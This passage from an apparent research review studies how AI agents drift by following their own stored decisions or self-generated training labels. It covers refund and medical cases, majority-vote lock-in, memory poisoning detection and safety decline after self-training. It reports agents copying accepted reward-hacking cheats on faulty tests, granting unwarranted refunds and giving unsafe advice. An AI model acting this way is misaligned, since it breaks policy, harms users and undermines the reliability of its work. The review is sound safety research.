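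A medical example shows that a model can also decline to follow its memory. The records gave emergency visits very low scores because earlier patients had gone to hospital and learned that nothing serious was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a person with a gunshot wound to rest and breathe deeply. In a similar case, Claude Sonnet 4 told the person to call an ambulance. It distinguished the earlier cases, in the legal sense, by reasoning that the low scores came from patients who had turned out not to have an emergency.

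### A simulated refund desk

The third experiment most closely resembles the online shop. Qwen2.5-72B played both the customer and the service agent for 100 rounds. In each round the customer raised a problem or asked about a policy, and the agent chose an action, such as an explanation, an exchange or a refund. An evaluator then gave a score and a comment, which went into the agent's memory. Every ten rounds, the researchers checked the agent's conduct on ten test queries.

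The agent's unsafe rate was stable until it rose abruptly at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that it then began to associate refunds with high ratings. By the end, it tended to issue refunds regardless of what the customer had asked.

This looks like drift from a precedent, since the agent made the decision itself, stored it and then decided other cases differently. But the evidence is one run, and with ten test queries a single changed answer moves the rate by ten percentage points. The timing suggests that the refund caused the change but doesn't prove it. Restarting the agent from round 60 with that refund deleted from its memory would test this.

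The agent also saw a success rate for each type of action. If it had rarely tried refunds before, one high rating could have pushed their success rate close to 100%. This would explain why the change was so sudden, and it would mean the agent was following a statistic more than a particular past case. Hiding each success rate until the action had a minimum number of ratings might then have prevented the collapse.

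It is also unclear what the service evaluator rewarded. The evaluator prompt in the paper's appendix is for a sales test, in which a customer asks for something a drone can't do and gives a high score only if the seller lies about it. If the service evaluator was similarly extreme, the result is weak evidence about ordinary customers.

No published study of refunds or customer service seems to have followed an agent making discretionary decisions from its own records for more than these 100 rounds. Xiong and colleagues ran agents through thousands of tasks, but those tasks had known answers. It is less clear whether anyone has done a long study of this kind on content moderation or access permissions, where an agent also has to interpret a rule.

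### How ratings give drift a direction

Precedent alone doesn't favour extensions of a rule over contractions, but ratings can. Suppose the shop's agent grants a share p of its borderline requests. Customers give a high rating to a refund with probability a, and to a refusal with probability b. If the shop keeps only the highly rated decisions, the share of refunds in the record is

p′ = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

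If the agent then grants requests at the same rate as its record, the odds of a refund are multiplied by a/b each time the record is renewed. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, an agent that starts by granting half of its borderline requests will grant 75%, then 90%, then 96%. This happens even if no customer lies, because people are happier when they get their money back. If refunds and refusals earned high ratings equally often, the share would stay at 50%. A real agent copies its record less faithfully and also has a written policy to consult, so the example shows the direction of the change more reliably than its speed.

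In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of ratings over three rounds. They gave nine models a memory that mixed correct and misleading entries, and asked them related questions about subjects such as health, finance and customer service. After each round, the program added the model's answer to the memory. In one version it also added the reaction of a simulated user, who praised risky shortcuts and criticised cautious advice.

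In the 108 question-and-answer cases, the results by model give these average rates of unsafe answers:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers stored without ratings | 76.2% | 77.5% | 75.2% |
| Answers stored with biased ratings | 76.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |

Storing the answers alone made little difference to the average, while storing them with biased ratings raised it by about nine points. (The paper's text gives pooled averages that include a second set of tasks, but some of these don't match its results by model.) The effect was larger for some models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ended at 55% without ratings and 80% with them.

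The second set had 83 tasks that required tools. The unsafe rate on these tasks tended to rise from round to round even without ratings. For Qwen3-32B it also rose from 78.3% to 89.2% with no memory, so the later tasks were probably harder. The best comparison is therefore between agents with and without ratings in the same round.

These results support the idea that ratings can influence an agent's behavior through its stored answers. They don't show whether real users' ratings would make its advice safer or riskier, because the researchers designed the simulated user to prefer risky advice. The memory was also misleading from the start, which is why the unsafe rate was already about 76% in the first round.

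Xie and colleagues also gave the agents tools to correct misleading entries and check facts on the web. With biased ratings, these tools reduced Gemini's third-round rate from 80% to 30%. Even with them, the rate rose from 19% to 30% over the three rounds.

Feedback from another source can have the opposite effect. *MemComposer* (2026) describes an airline agent that offered a customer a $100 travel certificate that the policy didn't allow. The customer might have rated the offer highly, but a review of the conversation marked it as a violation, and marked it again when the agent repeated it. The resulting lesson warned against offering compensation without a valid reason under the policy.

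### Treating memories as references

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy similar to a rule about precedent. They told the agent to treat its memories only as references and to decide independently in the current context. With this instruction, the coding agent refused 66.9% of the harmful requests, up from 54.4%, and the attack success rate fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. The agent still solved 60% of the 50 software problems. In the 40 invented cases, the average unsafe rate fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

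The recovery was partial in both tests. The coding agent had lost 72 refusals out of 160 and regained 20 (about 28%). The unsafe rate also fell, by about 28% of the increase that memory had caused. Memory's effect should have largely disappeared if the agents had obeyed the new instruction and had followed their memories only because they took them for binding rules.

One likely reason is that past cases influence a model whatever their official status, as in the refund decisions that Yao and colleagues tested. Removing this influence isn't always desirable, since a past case can be good evidence about the right answer. But the fact that one customer was happy to get a refund they hadn't requested is no reason to refund another who has only asked about exchanges.

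The difference between a reference and a rule hardly applies to the coding agent, because its memory contained no rule about which requests to refuse. The instruction may have helped by directing the agent's attention back to the request. The researchers also combined it with warnings suited to the task, such as a reminder about safety when writing code. These warnings may have produced some of the improvement, and testing them alone would show how much.

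*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 40-case test on 11 newer models. Each cell of the table lists the percentages of unsafe responses without a memory, with a memory, and with a memory plus a prompt meant to reduce the memory's influence.

| Model | Sales | Customer service | Medicine | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 50 / 30 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
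| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 60 / 50 | 0 / 30 / 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 / 80 / 80 | 0 / 90 / 70 | 0 / 60 / 50 | 0 / 40 / 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 / 90 / 0 | 0 / 100 / 70 | 0 / 100 / 80 | 0 / 20 / 0 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 70 / 90 / 90 | 10 / 100 / 90 | 0 / 80 / 60 | 0 / 40 / 30 |
| GLM-4.7 | 80 / 100 / 30 | 0 / 100 / 90 | 0 / 80 / 60 | 0 / 40 / 30 |
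| Grok 4 | 40 / 70 / 10 | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 70 / 80 | 10 / 60 / 40 |
| Kimi K2 | 60 / 80 / 100 | 0 / 90 / 80 | 0 / 50 / 60 | 0 / 40 / 20 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 50 / 80 / 100 | 0 / 100 / 100 | 0 / 80 / 70 | 0 / 50 / 60 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 50 / 100 / 80 | 0 / 100 / 80 | 0 / 70 / 70 | 0 / 30 / 20 |
| Average | 48 / 81 / 54 | 1 / 89 / 80 | 0 / 64 / 55 | 1 / 32 / 24 |

The results are clearest for customer service. Almost every response was safe without a memory, but with a memory, 10 of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in at least 90% of cases. The prompt made only a small difference in customer service. In sales, its effect ranged from complete success with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to a higher unsafe rate with Kimi K2 and Seed-OSS. If the cases were again split evenly, each percentage comes from ten cases, so a ten-point change is a single case and may be due to chance.

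In sales, ten of the models gave unsafe responses 40% to 80% of the time even without a memory, so something other than past cases caused much of the unsafe behavior. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe responses in any condition, although Claude Sonnet 4 had given 23 in the earlier experiment. A model can evidently read such records without acting on them. The replication isn't fully independent, since several researchers worked on both studies. It also shares the original's main weakness, which is that people wrote the histories.

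### Memories that don't apply

Agents also apply memories to unrelated tasks. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects the settings an agent chooses when it uses another program. In one example, the agent remembers that a user likes to skim novels. When it later merges a large product catalogue, it chooses a quick check of the data instead of a thorough one.

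The researchers wrote 105 scenarios of this kind. The memories described traits from the user's private life, such as impatience, thrift or comfort with risk, while the tasks came from fields such as healthcare, law and finance. For each scenario, the researchers listed the settings that mattered and measured the share that the agent set worse than it did without a memory. Neutral memories of the same length and style served as a control. Across eight models, the biased memories worsened 38% to 83% of these settings, compared with 5% to 12% for the neutral ones.

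The models failed to distinguish the current situation from the one a memory came from. When the researchers put the memories directly into the prompt, each one stated its original private context, so the model had enough information to tell that the memory was irrelevant. Commonly used memory programs made this harder by dropping the context when they stored a preference, which turned a habit in one part of life into a general instruction. However, the memories were the user's preferences, not the agent's earlier decisions. The results show that models are poor at judging when a memory applies, and an agent would need the same skill to use its own decisions well.

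The figures come from a worst-case test. The researchers revised each scenario up to four times to make the effect on GPT-5.2 as large as possible, so the results don't indicate how often this happens in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from shared words, such as "quick" in both the memory and the list of settings. To check this, they swapped memories between scenarios so that the words no longer matched, and 85% of the effect remained in Gemini 3.1 Pro and 41% in GPT-5.4.

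Telling GPT-5.4 to assess each memory and ignore the irrelevant ones reduced the share of worsened settings from 50% to 33%, which was still far above the 7% with neutral memories. A separate model that filtered memories before the agent saw them removed every biased memory in the 105 scenarios. On 50 harder cases that mixed relevant and irrelevant memories, it kept only 61% of the relevant ones and let through 10.3% of the irrelevant ones. A shop that filtered its precedents this way might lose many of the useful ones.

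*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) lets a retail agent use past runs to learn how the policy was applied, but requires it to check that the evidence fits the present request and policy. The agent also has access to the records behind each stored insight. This instruction is more specific and demanding than a general warning that memories are only references, and is close to telling the agent to distinguish earlier cases from the present one.

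### Copying an accepted cheat

A stored decision may have more influence if it is marked as approved. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this with teams of coding agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test and required agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. Agents could also read a file of their teammates' programs, which an automatic check had labelled accepted or rejected.

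Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented copying. In one experiment, a reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In another, a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Overruling a bad decision may therefore be much less effective if agents can still read it. Vaid didn't test removing a rejected cheat from the record.

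Changing the status of the whole record had even less effect. When a heading described the record as information only, GPT-4.1's copying fell from 86% to 80%, which is consistent with the weak effect of calling memories "references".

Vaid considers two explanations for how an accepted cheat influences agents. It may act as permission, or it may give them a method that works. In support of the first explanation, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when they learned only that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such message. In support of the second, agents also copied rejected cheats, which gave them a method without permission. A refund agent already has a method for issuing refunds, so the second explanation would matter less there, and labels marking past decisions as accepted or rejected might make more difference.

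The effect also depends on the model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the pattern appeared in every OpenAI model tested and in two open-weight models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where its input included a cheat that had been accepted.

These experiments mainly concern other agents' decisions, whereas drift as defined here comes from a system's own. One experiment came closer to testing drift by presenting the same accepted cheat either as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was attributed to a teammate, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was attributed to themselves. An agent can therefore follow a bad decision that appears to be its own. The researchers had planted that attempt, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would build up such a record unaided.

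How much cheating carried over to new work depended on what the agent kept. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record for the second problem was empty. Among agents whose first record was also empty, 32% cheated. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. Brief notes therefore passed on little of the habit in this test. A memory that kept the full program and its "accepted" label might pass on more.

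## Training a model to agree with its own answers

Training can store a model's past decisions in its weights instead of in a searchable memory. When developers have questions but no correct answers, they train the model on its own answers, called *pseudo-labels*, and treat them as correct.

Training a model to agree with its own answers is attractive because human checking is slow and expensive. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways of training models with less human checking, and warns that feedback is more prone to correlated errors when it rests on less independent evidence. Training a model on its own grading adds no independent evidence, but it often improves the model's accuracy.

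### Three meanings of self-consistency

"Self-consistency" can mean agreement among samples, agreement with earlier labels, or agreement across rewordings. Suppose the shop's model has to decide a refund request from day 35. If it refuses in seven of eight answers, its current samples mostly agree. If a training round in March labeled the request "refuse" and the model still refuses in April, it agrees with its earlier label. If it also refuses when someone paraphrases the customer's message, it agrees across rewordings.

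Only the label from March is a precedent in the strict sense, because it is the only earlier ruling. The eight samples come from the same model at the same moment, and none is a reason for another. Once training rewards the majority answer, they become a record of past rulings, because the changed weights produce the next eight samples. Agreement across rewordings doesn't involve past answers, so a model could answer every wording the same way and still drift if that shared answer changed over time.

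### How majority-vote training works

*Majority-vote training* rewards a model's sampled answers for matching its most frequent answer. Yuxin Zuo and co-workers introduced the best-known version in 2025 as test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps learning from new questions that come without answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites a case in which the majority answer of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of a standard set of 500 maths problems before training and 85.2% afterwards.

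For each question, the training program takes these steps:

1. It draws several answers from the model, with some randomness.
2. It counts them and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label.
3. It gives a reward of 1 to each sample that matches the label and 0 to the others.
4. It adjusts the weights so that answers with an above-average reward become more likely and the rest less likely.
5. When it returns to the question, it draws new samples from the changed model.

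Suppose the shop's model would refuse the day-35 request 55% of the time and pay 45% of the time. The program draws eight samples, and by chance five of them are "pay". "Pay" becomes the label, although the model was more likely to refuse. The average reward is 5/8, so the program makes "pay" more likely and "refuse" less likely.

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, analyse a simple form of this update. With only two possible answers, the log-odds of the winning answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by

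2ηf(1 − f)

where f is the winner's share of the vote and η is the size of the training step. The table shows what happens with η = 1 if "pay" wins the first vote by 5 to 3 and the second by 6 to 2. The last column counts a tie as a coin toss.

| | Chance of paying | Chance that "pay" wins the next vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45% | 39% |
| After the 5–3 vote | 57% | 64% |
| After the 6–2 vote | 66% | 81% |

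Steps are smaller in practice. In the main setting that Hwang and colleagues tested, η was typically about 0.1, so a 5–3 vote would move the chance of paying only from 45% to about 46%. The direction is still the same, however, and the program takes many such steps.

The formula also produces the largest changes when votes are close, which is when the model has the least basis for choosing. If the vote is 4–4, the program picks a winner at random and changes the log-odds by 0.5η, more than twice the change from a 7–1 vote. A unanimous vote changes nothing, because every sample's reward equals the average.

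### How a close vote becomes permanent

When two answers start nearly level, the first few votes are close to coin tosses. The answer that gets ahead is then more likely to win the next vote, and its lead eventually grows too large for ordinary bad luck to reverse. Hwang and colleagues call a question decided once one answer reaches a probability of 95%. They kept training on some sets of questions for 300 steps, and the answer didn't change again for any of the 1,792 decided questions.

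They also derived the probability of each outcome. Let g be the initial gap between the two leading answers, measured as ln(p₁ / p₂). If training steps are small and each answer has its own separate score, the runner-up wins with probability

P = 1 − Φ(g / (σ√η))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and σ measures the total random variation from the votes during the race. The runner-up wins if this variation favors it by more than the initial gap.

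For two answers and eight samples per vote, σ works out at about 0.49. With η = 0.1, the formula gives these chances:

| Initial split | Chance that the runner-up wins |
|---|---|
| 51–49 | 40% |
| 52–48 | 30% |
| 55–45 | 10% |
| 60–40 | 0.5% |

Chance matters a great deal for requests near the boundary of a rule and hardly at all for others. Smaller training steps reduce its influence because the model goes through more votes before it changes much. With steps a third as large, the less common answer in a 55–45 split would win only about 1% of the time.

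In a real network the answers share weights, so a change to one answer's score also changes the others. If one of the leaders has close links to an unpopular answer, training pulls it down as the unpopular answer declines. Hwang and colleagues add a term B for this effect and replace σ with a value adjusted for the same links:

P = 1 − Φ((g + B) / (σ√η))

B can be negative and larger in magnitude than g, in which case the runner-up is the favourite from the start. Without B, the formula needed a step size 12 to 40 times the true one to fit the outcomes.

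The researchers tested their predictions on three models with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, each trained on 500 multiple-choice questions. Before training, they simulated each race from the model's initial scores and the links between its answers. These simulations predicted the results more accurately than a statistical model fitted to the results afterwards, which is strong evidence that the model's state at the start of training determines most of the outcome.

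Questions also influenced one another. When the researchers trained the model on 64 questions together, the answer that led at the start won in 68% of cases, compared with 83% when each question was trained alone. Questions that settled early made their winning answers more likely on the others. This resembles precedent, since a ruling on one case changes the odds in another, but there is no stored case to distinguish or overrule. The answers were single letters from A to J, so the model may partly have been learning to favour a letter rather than a way of reasoning.

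Lock-in can also preserve a correct answer. For the smallest Qwen model, the leading answer was wrong and the runner-up right on 113 of the 500 questions, and early luck could lock in the correct answer on these. The formula covers only competition between the top two answers. When the researchers' check had flagged a question and at least three answers were close, an answer from outside the top two won 31% to 61% of the time. The experiments left out long written answers, larger models and several of the safeguards that developers normally use to limit how much training changes a model, so it is unclear how often lock-in would be this complete in a full-scale system.

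### Labels carried over from earlier rounds

In ordinary majority-vote training, the old votes persist only through their effect on the weights. *ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the old labels and counts them directly. It trains a judge, a model that reads two responses to the same request and decides which is better. Developers use such judges to train other models.

Each time the program reaches a pair, it samples eight verdicts and scores them +1 or −1, depending on which response they favour. It then calculates

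label = sign(c + m)

where c is the average of the current verdicts and m is the average of all earlier labels for that pair, beginning with the untrained model's. If the two cancel exactly, the program gives no reward. In the researchers' own illustration, c is −0.2 and m is +0.5, so the label is positive. Most of the current samples favour one response, but the record favours the other, and the program trains the model to follow the record.

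This is precedent in the strict sense, and a strong form of it. If every earlier label for a pair was +1, then even if all eight current verdicts were −1, they would only cancel out the earlier labels, and a reversal could come only in a later round. A wrong first label is therefore hard to overrule if the next few rounds repeat it.

The labels nevertheless became more accurate, matching human preferences 80.25% of the time at the start and 91.5% after 320 training steps. The 8-billion-weight judge averaged 73.5 across five tests, compared with 70.9 before training, 71.7 after majority-vote training and 72.5 after training on human labels. The researchers had still used human labels for only one purpose, to remove pairs that the model already judged correctly in all eight samples.

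The old labels' contribution to the gain is less clear. Without them, the score fell from 73.5 to 70.4, slightly below the untrained judge. But the full system also gives a small bonus to written critiques that resemble one another. Without that bonus, the judge with old labels scored 72.2, only half a point more than plain majority voting. The old labels may mainly have protected the judge from a side effect of the bonus.

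The training also made the judge more consistent under one kind of rewording, swapping the order of the two responses, which often changes a judge's verdict. When the researchers counted a verdict as correct only if it was right in both orders, the 4-billion-parameter judge's score rose from 59.9 to 65.2. Training on human labels raised it to 61.3. The reward had not depended on the order of the responses.

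*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second method, in which an earlier label overrides a later one. The program stores a model's sampled answers to a question the first time they all agree. If a later vote on that question gives a different answer, the program discards the new label and trains the model to reproduce the stored answers. In a test on maths problems, accuracy was 58.4% with this rule and 56.3% without it. The rule protects wrong answers as much as right ones, because the program checks only whether the samples once agreed.

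Wilson and colleagues found that old labels can be less useful than fresh ones even when they are nearly as accurate. After 20 training steps, they relabelled the model's current answers with the majority answers the model gave before training. These old labels were right on 33% of problems, compared with 35% for fresh majority labels. But they produced only 63% of the change in the weights that correct labels would have produced, while fresh labels produced 98%.

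The findings are compatible. Liang and colleagues combined old labels with current votes on two-way choices, whereas Wilson and colleagues replaced the current votes entirely on problems with many possible answers. An old label can steady a judge that wavers between two verdicts but be less useful to a model whose answers have changed.

### When agreement rises and accuracy falls

Wang and colleagues separate two reasons why a majority label can be wrong. An answer the model usually gives less often may win the vote by chance, or the model's most likely answer may be wrong. Larger samples fix the first problem, but in the second case they make the wrong answer more likely to win. If a model is right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a majority vote over nine samples gives the right answer about 27% of the time, over 33 samples about 12%, and over 101 samples about 2%.

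In symbols, let ρ be the chance that one sample is correct and m the number of samples. For a question with two possible answers, if ρ is at least ½ + γ, the chance of a wrong label is at most

e^(−2mγ²)

If ρ is at most ½ − γ, the chance of a wrong label is at least 1 minus the same quantity. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which case applies, because a large majority for a wrong answer looks the same as one for a right answer.

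The clearest failure came from training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, on the same 30 problems from a hard mathematics competition up to 240 times. The majority labels were almost always wrong. During training, the share of samples that agreed with them rose steadily towards 100%, and accuracy fell to zero.

This was an extreme case. The model answered only 0.8% of these problems correctly before training, so it had little accuracy to lose. More worryingly, its accuracy on 1,351 easier maths questions fell from 39.5% to 10.9% after standard majority-vote training. On a third set, 500 problems of mixed difficulty, the same method raised the model's accuracy from 50.7% to 62.3%. Starting accuracy alone doesn't explain which runs failed. Larger models mostly improved, and the 7-billion-weight version gained on all six sets of questions.

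### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Majority-vote training works much better than it should if wrong labels simply taught wrong answers. Wilson and colleagues explain this by looking at the whole batch of questions used for one update. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The rest came from the other questions in the batch, which change the same weights.

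Suppose a batch contains 256 problems and the majority answer is wrong on many of them. Each wrong label pushes the weights in some direction. If these directions are unrelated, the size of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of problems. The useful part of the update has a shared direction, so it grows in proportion to the number of problems and eventually outweighs the errors. Bias outweighed random movement at the shop's boundary for the same reason.

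To test this, the researchers compared the update from various faulty rewards with the update from correct ones. A similarity of 1 means that the two point the same way, and a negative value means that the faulty update points away from the correct one. (Estimates can come out slightly above 1 by chance.)

| Source of the errors | Share of rewards wrong | Similarity to the correct update |
|---|---|---|
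| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
| Random errors | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| Errors that depend on length | 9.7% | 0.773 |
| Errors that depend on length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| Errors that depend on length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

To create errors that depend on length, the researchers marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. When a fifth of the rewards were wrong, random errors didn't measurably harm the direction of the update, but errors with a common pattern nearly destroyed it. A larger batch can't remove the effect of patterned errors, because it grows as fast as the useful part of the update.

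Training could improve the model's answers even on problems with wrong labels. In the first batch for one model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the update as a whole was expected to make correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The model also improved on problems outside its training set. Of 66 hard problems where its majority answer was wrong at first, it got 13 right by majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as chance would produce.

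*ConsistRM* offers some independent support, since wrong labels did no visible harm to its judge. When Liang and colleagues removed the labels that conflicted with human preferences, about a tenth of the total late in training, and trained the judge again, its average score fell only from 73.5 to 73.3.

Correct labels still train a model better than majority labels do, despite cancellation. On the 500 maths problems, 20 steps of majority-vote training raised the accuracy of single answers by 23.7 percentage points, close to the 26.2 points from correct labels. But the accuracy of the majority of 64 answers rose by only 2.5 points, compared with 9.8 with correct labels. Most of the benefit of majority-vote training came from making single answers as accurate as the majority already was. The training also increased the amount by which the agreement rate exceeded accuracy, from 9 points to 15.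 With correct labels, that gap stayed at 9 to 10 points.

The collapse on the competition problems and the cancellation of errors occurred under very different conditions. Wilson and colleagues used 256 new problems at each step and trained for only 26 steps. Wang and colleagues trained their small model repeatedly on the same 30 problems, in batches of 24, so an error on one problem returned in every pass and had few others to cancel it. The model also got almost nothing right, which left little useful signal to add up. In the lock-in experiments, many runs trained on a single question, so no other questions could dilute the effect of its label.

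Wilson and colleagues themselves expect majority-vote training to fail when a program revisits the same questions or when many questions share a misconception. Even in their short run, errors from different steps overlapped slightly and, over nine steps, built up a little faster than independent errors would. Nobody knows whether that small excess would stay harmless over thousands of steps.

For the shop, mistakes that recur matter more than mistakes peculiar to one request, such as misreading a customer's delivery date. If the model is swayed slightly too much by any sympathetic story, it makes the same mistake in hundreds of requests, and each wrong label pushes the weights in the same direction. More requests would then make the leniency more certain.

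### Safety after self-training

Self-training can also change behavior that is not directly related to the training tasks. Shao and colleagues, whose memory experiments showed a coding agent refusing fewer harmful requests, found a similar decline when training changed the weights. They trained two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models for 200 steps using Absolute Zero, a method in which one model invents programming tasks and then learns to solve them. Every ten steps, they measured how safely each model responded to 400 harmful requests. The share of safe responses fell gradually in both models.

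This training rewarded correct results, not agreement. A program ran the model's code to check every solution, so the feedback came from outside the model. The decline therefore shows that a model can lose some of its caution while it learns from tasks it created, even when the feedback is sound. It isn't evidence that self-consistency erodes safety. Like the effect of the coding agent's memory, it is spillover and not drift from precedent.

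The decline is gradual, so no single step stands out as the cause, which matters for anyone who tests a model only before and after training. Two runs can't show how general the pattern is, though larger models in the study, including one with 70 billion weights, were also less safe after training on their own data. Extra safety training only partly reversed the decline. For one of the 7-billion-weight models, it raised the share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below the level before self-training.

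Comparing the model with one trained on tasks written by people would help isolate the cause. If the second model's safety fell just as much, the cause would be narrow training on code rather than the first model's role in producing its own tasks.

### Judgements without an answer key

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers, but majority-vote training doesn't need them. A program could take votes on whether a missed flight is an exceptional circumstance, and the same arithmetic would apply to close votes. A shared leaning would be harder to notice, though, because there would be no correct update to compare it with.

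Some evidence comes from a related method that looks for labels that fit together across many questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, give a set of labels the score

U = αP − I

P is high when a pretrained model can predict each label from all the others. The term I is the number of contradictions, such as judging response A better than B and also B better than A. The constant α sets the balance between P and I. Without the second term, the method could score well by giving every question the same label.

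The search begins with eight random labels. It then picks one example at a time, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the existing labels, repairs any contradictions, and usually keeps the result only if the score improves. Existing labels thus act as precedents for new ones, but the program can also change them later, which amounts to overruling them. Even so, the search often became trapped in a poor solution when the researchers began with random labels for every example or with the model's unaided guesses.

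Wen and colleagues tested the method on four main tasks:

- In deciding whether claims were true and whether solutions to maths problems were correct, models trained on the labels matched models trained on correct answers.
- In choosing the more helpful and harmless of two responses, they did better than models trained on labels from individual human annotators. The test standard was the majority view of four people.
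- In guessing which of two blog posts a man had written, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people.

The researchers also used the method to train a version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet. A judge trained on self-generated labels for 5,000 pairs of responses supplied the rewards. On average, this assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels, but it did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and coding. Anthropic's own production judge gave the scores, so they measure agreement with the standard the company already used.

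Helpfulness and harmlessness are at least partly value judgements, so labels that a model produces itself can follow widely shared human values. But the method did no better than chance in a further experiment, where the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The labels could be coherent, but they followed the model's existing idea of a good poem, which had nothing to do with the sun.

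*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation in which coherence is a form of regularisation. It stops a model from fitting a few labels too closely, in this case by keeping it near what it learned in pretraining. The theory gives a lower bound on accuracy in the worst case, and the bound is best when pretraining is a good guide to the task. Pretraining is plausibly a good guide to arithmetic and to common opinions about helpfulness, but it is much less likely to be a good guide to one shop's policy, which may appear nowhere in the training data.

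None of these studies repeatedly trained a model on its own rulings about a disputed rule, then measured whether it had become more permissive. *ConsistRM* comes closest, since its judge made value judgements over several rounds and moved towards human preferences. But those preferences came from a broad collection of requests, and most people can see why one answer is more helpful than another. If the shop's managers accept only illness and postal failures as exceptional, a model trained to agree with itself cannot learn this from its own answers. It would probably adopt the ordinary English meaning of "exceptional" and apply it more and more consistently.

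## How cumulative drift could be measured

Drift is a claim about causes, so a change in the refund rate isn't enough to show that the shop's agent has drifted. Someone has to find out whether the agent would decide the same request differently if its own past rulings were absent, corrected or in another order. Let H be the agent's actual record, H′ an altered version, and p(x; H) the chance that the agent approves request x after consulting H. The effect of the alteration is

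p(x; H) − p(x; H′)

The request, the model and its instructions have to be the same on both sides, so that only the record differs.

### What existing measures capture

Lam and colleagues define drift as a distance between an agent's memory and a trusted record. With M for the memory after a number of updates, K for the trusted record and E for an embedding, the distance is

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

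The score is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way. In practice, K would be an unalterable log of what the agent observed. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no values of δ from a running system or a simulation.

This measure could reveal a summary that has lost important details, but it compares texts rather than decisions. Changing "may refund" to "must refund" barely changes an embedding, yet it could change the decision in every borderline case. The measure also misses drift caused by an accurate memory. If the agent gave refunds on days 33, 36 and 41, a memory that lists them accurately has a distance of 0, even if the agent then treats them as precedent.

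Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, come closer to the causal question. Their program saves an agent's state just before it acts and then continues from that point twice, once with the original memories and once with a single memory rewritten to remove any suspected harmful instruction. It records four yes-or-no results:

- *Action change*: the agent's next step uses a different tool, different details or a different sequence.
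- *Attack removal*: an attack succeeds with the original memory and fails with the rewritten one.
- *Violation removal*: the agent breaks a policy only with the original memory.
- *Task recovery*: the agent completes its task only with the rewritten memory.

The program repeats each pair of runs three times and takes the majority result for each item. The *memory drift score* is the list of four results:

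(action change, attack removal, violation removal, task recovery)

These results come from running agents, but the harmful memories came from attacks, not from the agents' own accumulated rulings. Replaying every task is slow, so the researchers also trained a model to predict the scores. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, this predictor found 55% to 73% of the harmful memories when the threshold allowed it to flag 10% of the harmless ones. On the benchmark where about 4% of memories were harmful, roughly four in five flagged memories would be false alarms at that threshold.

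Pan and colleagues acknowledge that changing one memory at a time misses interactions between memories. Suppose the shop's agent would approve a day-38 request if it saw at least two of its three late refunds. Removing any one changes nothing, so each scores zero, even though removing all three would lead to a refusal. The last three items also count only improvements after a memory is rewritten, but a study of drift has to count changes for the worse as well.

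*Agent Drift* combines 12 measures into an Agent Stability Index:

ASI = 0.30C + 0.25T + 0.25I + 0.20B

C, T, I and B are each the average of three measures. They cover, respectively, consistency of responses, use of tools, coordination between agents, and limits on behaviour, such as the rate of human intervention. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability. The first 20 interactions provide the baseline, and the system raises an alarm if the index stays below 0.75 for three successive windows of 50 interactions. The paper's figures are simulated, so they show what follows from its assumptions.

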